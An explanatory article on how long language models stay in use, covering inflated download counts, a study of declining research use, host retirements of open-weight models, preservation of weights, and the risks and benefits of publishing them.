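GPT-2 is downloaded ten million times a month, but it certainly has far fewer users than that. Companies test their software automatically, often on a fresh virtual computer that has to download everything again. If a company ran 500 such tests a day and each one downloaded GPT-2, that would make 15,000 downloads a month. All ten million could come from 675 companies like this, even if nobody read the model's output.

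Longpre and colleagues found that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, automatically downloaded Meta's small OPT-125M model whenever its developers tested changes to the program. Hardly anyone used the model otherwise.

BERT's monthly downloads rose by 42% in just over three months, almost eight years after its release. This growth also looks more like automated downloading than new demand from people. A change in one widely used program could cause such a jump, and it is hard to see why so many more people would suddenly need the model.

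To reduce the problem, Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day. They still thought automated software inflated the figures for models from before 2023, so their main results include only downloads made when a model was less than a year old. This is a sensible way to compare the popularity of new models, but it also excludes genuine downloads of older models, so those results cannot show how long people keep using a model.

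Downloads can also understate use. A company may download a model once and use it to serve a million customers for three years. People who use an open-weight model through a paid host don't download it. A fall in downloads could therefore mean that people have abandoned a model, or that those who want it already have it.

### How use in research declines

Scientific papers are better evidence of actual use, because researchers usually describe the models they worked with. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) examined 62 language models and more than 108,000 papers that cited them between 2019 and 2025. It used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to identify the papers that had used a model to produce a result, rather than merely mentioning it, and found about 22,500.

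Use of a typical model rose after release, peaked and then declined. The peak came four years after release for models released in 2019, two years for those from 2022 and a year and a half for those from 2023.

Trišović defines a model's lifespan as the time during which its yearly use stays above half of its peak. To estimate it, the study fits a curve to each model's use:

use at age t = h − b × (t − p)²

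Here p is the age at which use peaks, h is the height of the peak, and b measures how sharply use rises and falls. Use is at half its peak when b × (t − p)² equals h ÷ 2, which happens once on each side of the peak. The time between those two points is the lifespan:

lifespan = 2 × √(h ÷ 2b)

The study also fits a single curve to all the models released in each year. The value of b is 0.06 for 2019 and 0.45 for 2023. If both curves have a height of 1, the lifespans are about 5.8 and 2.1 years. This agrees with the study's main estimate that lifespans shrink by 23% with each later year of release, which would reduce 5.8 years to about 2.0 over four years (5.8 × 0.77⁴).

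The figure for the newest models is partly a projection. Models from 2023 had only three yearly observations, and a curve of this kind can pass exactly through any three points. Their use is projected to fall to half its peak about 2.6 years after release, just after the last observation at about 2.5 years. When Trišović kept only models with at least four years of data, the time to peak use still shrank, but by 18% a year instead of 27%.

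Some older models kept most of their research use. In 2025 the largest version of GPT-2 still had 78% of its peak use in research, and RoBERTa Large, a relative of BERT that Meta built with academic partners, had 79%. These were the highest shares among the 26 older models compared. Transformer-XL ranked tenth with 47%, and the 16 models below it had lower shares.

The study cannot show whether publishing a model's weights prolongs its use, because it has almost no closed models to compare. In one part of the analysis, 53 of 55 models were open. It does show that researchers stop using models that are still available, so public weights preserve access to a model but don't keep people from wanting a newer one.

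The study's methods illustrate the advantage of open weights. Trišović used GPT-4.1 mini to sort citations, and other researchers won't be able to repeat that work on OpenAI's ordinary service after the company shuts the model down in January 2027. For the smaller task of telling apart different versions of a model from the same paper, Trišović used Llama 3.1 8B, which other researchers can download and keep.

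### How long is "indefinitely"?

Trišović writes that researchers can run archived open weights "indefinitely". That may be nearly true of a small, popular model, but for others it depends on whether anyone is willing to run the model and whether the software still works.

Paid hosts retire open-weight models for the same reasons developers retire closed ones. AWS will withdraw DeepSeek-R1 and Mixtral 8x7B in March 2027, when DeepSeek-R1 will be just over two years old and Mixtral more than three. OctoAI, which was quick to host WizardLM-2, closed its whole service on 31 October 2024 after Nvidia bought the company.

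If a host stops offering a model, its customers can move to another host or run the model themselves. Running it themselves is more practical if the model is small. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters and takes up about half a gigabyte, so it runs on an ordinary laptop. DeepSeek-R1's licence allows anyone to run it, but the model has 671 billion parameters. Even at 4 bits per parameter, it takes up about 336 gigabytes, far more than the memory of most home computers, so running it requires expensive equipment.

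Public weights can also become harder to run as software changes. In June 2026, the GPT-2 page on Hugging Face still included instructions for running the model with TensorFlow, a software framework from Google. The current generation of Hugging Face's Transformers library no longer supports TensorFlow, so those instructions require an older version. The page also explains how to run GPT-2 with newer programs such as vLLM, which did not exist when OpenAI released the model. Volunteers and companies have kept GPT-2 working with new software because it is famous and simple. A little-known model with an unusual design may have nobody to update its code.

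Users can save the code, libraries and settings together with the weights, which solves most of the software problem for as long as a computer can run the old programs. Even if nobody adapts the code for new accelerators, an ordinary processor can do the same calculations more slowly, and future computers should be fast enough to run today's smaller models that way.

Known faults also stay in old models. Nobody has to repair a model that its developer no longer supports, and people who build products with it inherit its weaknesses, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Cleaning up a dataset does not fix the models already trained on it. The organisation behind Stable Diffusion's training data removed the links to child abuse images in 2024, but existing copies of the model had already been trained on the original data.

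### Many copies, one website

A model is most likely to survive when unconnected people keep copies in different places. If ten people each have a copy, and each independently has a 50% chance of deleting it within ten years, the chance that all ten copies disappear is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If only one person has a copy, the chance of losing the model is 50%.

Popular models pass this test easily, but most models are rarely downloaded. Of the 1.88 million models on Hugging Face when Longpre and colleagues did their study, more than a million had fewer than 200 downloads. The AI Wire reported that by August 2026, 1.5% of the pages on the site accounted for 99.2% of downloads. For many rarely downloaded models, the copy on Hugging Face may be the only one outside the developer's own computers.

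Copies of a model on different Hugging Face pages are not independent, because a single rule change or technical failure at the site could affect them all. Hugging Face also avoids storing identical data twice, so a hundred duplicates need far less space than a hundred separate files.

Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face in September 2026. Nvidia, the leading maker of accelerators, benefits when people have many free models to run, so it has a commercial reason to keep the site going. But storing millions of rarely used models costs money, and a new owner could charge for them or delete them. Researchers who depend on an obscure model would be wise to keep their own copy, whoever owns the site.

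### The case for releasing weights and the case against

For someone who relies on a particular model, the main benefit of public weights is being able to keep using it after the developer retires it. A hospital that has spent six months testing an open-weight model can keep the same version for as long as it wants. It can also run the model on its own computers and keep patients' data away from outside companies.

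According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, groups that could never afford to train a large model can study one whose weights are public and adapt it to a minority language or a specialised task, and more people can look for faults. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that public weights spread the power to develop and govern AI beyond a few rich countries and companies.

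The risks come from the same lack of control. Users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further, and no provider can watch for misuse on a private computer. If people discover a dangerous ability a year after release, the developer can do very little. Häggström objected to Anthropic's promise on the grounds that a company might one day need to destroy a model. A company gives up that option when it publishes the weights.

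The framework cites the safety report for the view that the benefits may outweigh the additional risk. But the report says this depends on how much risk decision-makers will accept, and it makes the claim only about models that are not capable enough to be dangerous. That limit matters a great deal because the framework is about the most advanced models.

One way to judge a release is by its marginal risk, the safety report's term for the risk it adds beyond that from existing models and other technology. A model that is no better than ten others already online adds little risk, but many small increases can add up, and each one is permanent.

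### Publishing a model as a way of retiring it

A developer can also keep a model closed while it is commercially valuable and publish the weights once the developer has a better model. xAI did this with Grok 2, which it launched in August 2024. It released the weights on Hugging Face in August 2025, after Grok 3 and Grok 4 came out. Elon Musk, who runs the company, called the published model Grok 2.5.

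Anthropic stores its retired models and decides who may use them, whereas xAI lets anyone download Grok 2 but does not have to keep it running. For this reason, some people who campaigned for GPT-4o asked OpenAI to make its weights public. They would then have needed a computer to run the model on, or a host willing to offer it.

Waiting a year to publish a model's weights reduces both the commercial cost and the marginal risk. The safety report estimates that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so by the time a developer publishes a year-old model, people can usually download others about as capable. This argument is weaker for a model with a rare and dangerous skill, such as finding flaws in computer systems, because open models might still be far behind in that skill.

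A model with public weights can still be restricted by its licence or hard to run. Grok 2 comes with xAI's own licence, which forbids using it to train other general-purpose models. It also needs eight accelerators with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each, so few people can run it at home.

The published weights may not be those of the product people used. In March 2024, xAI released the base model of Grok-1, without the additional training that turned it into a chatbot. Researchers could study and adapt it, but people who missed the original Grok chatbot could not use the release to talk to it again.
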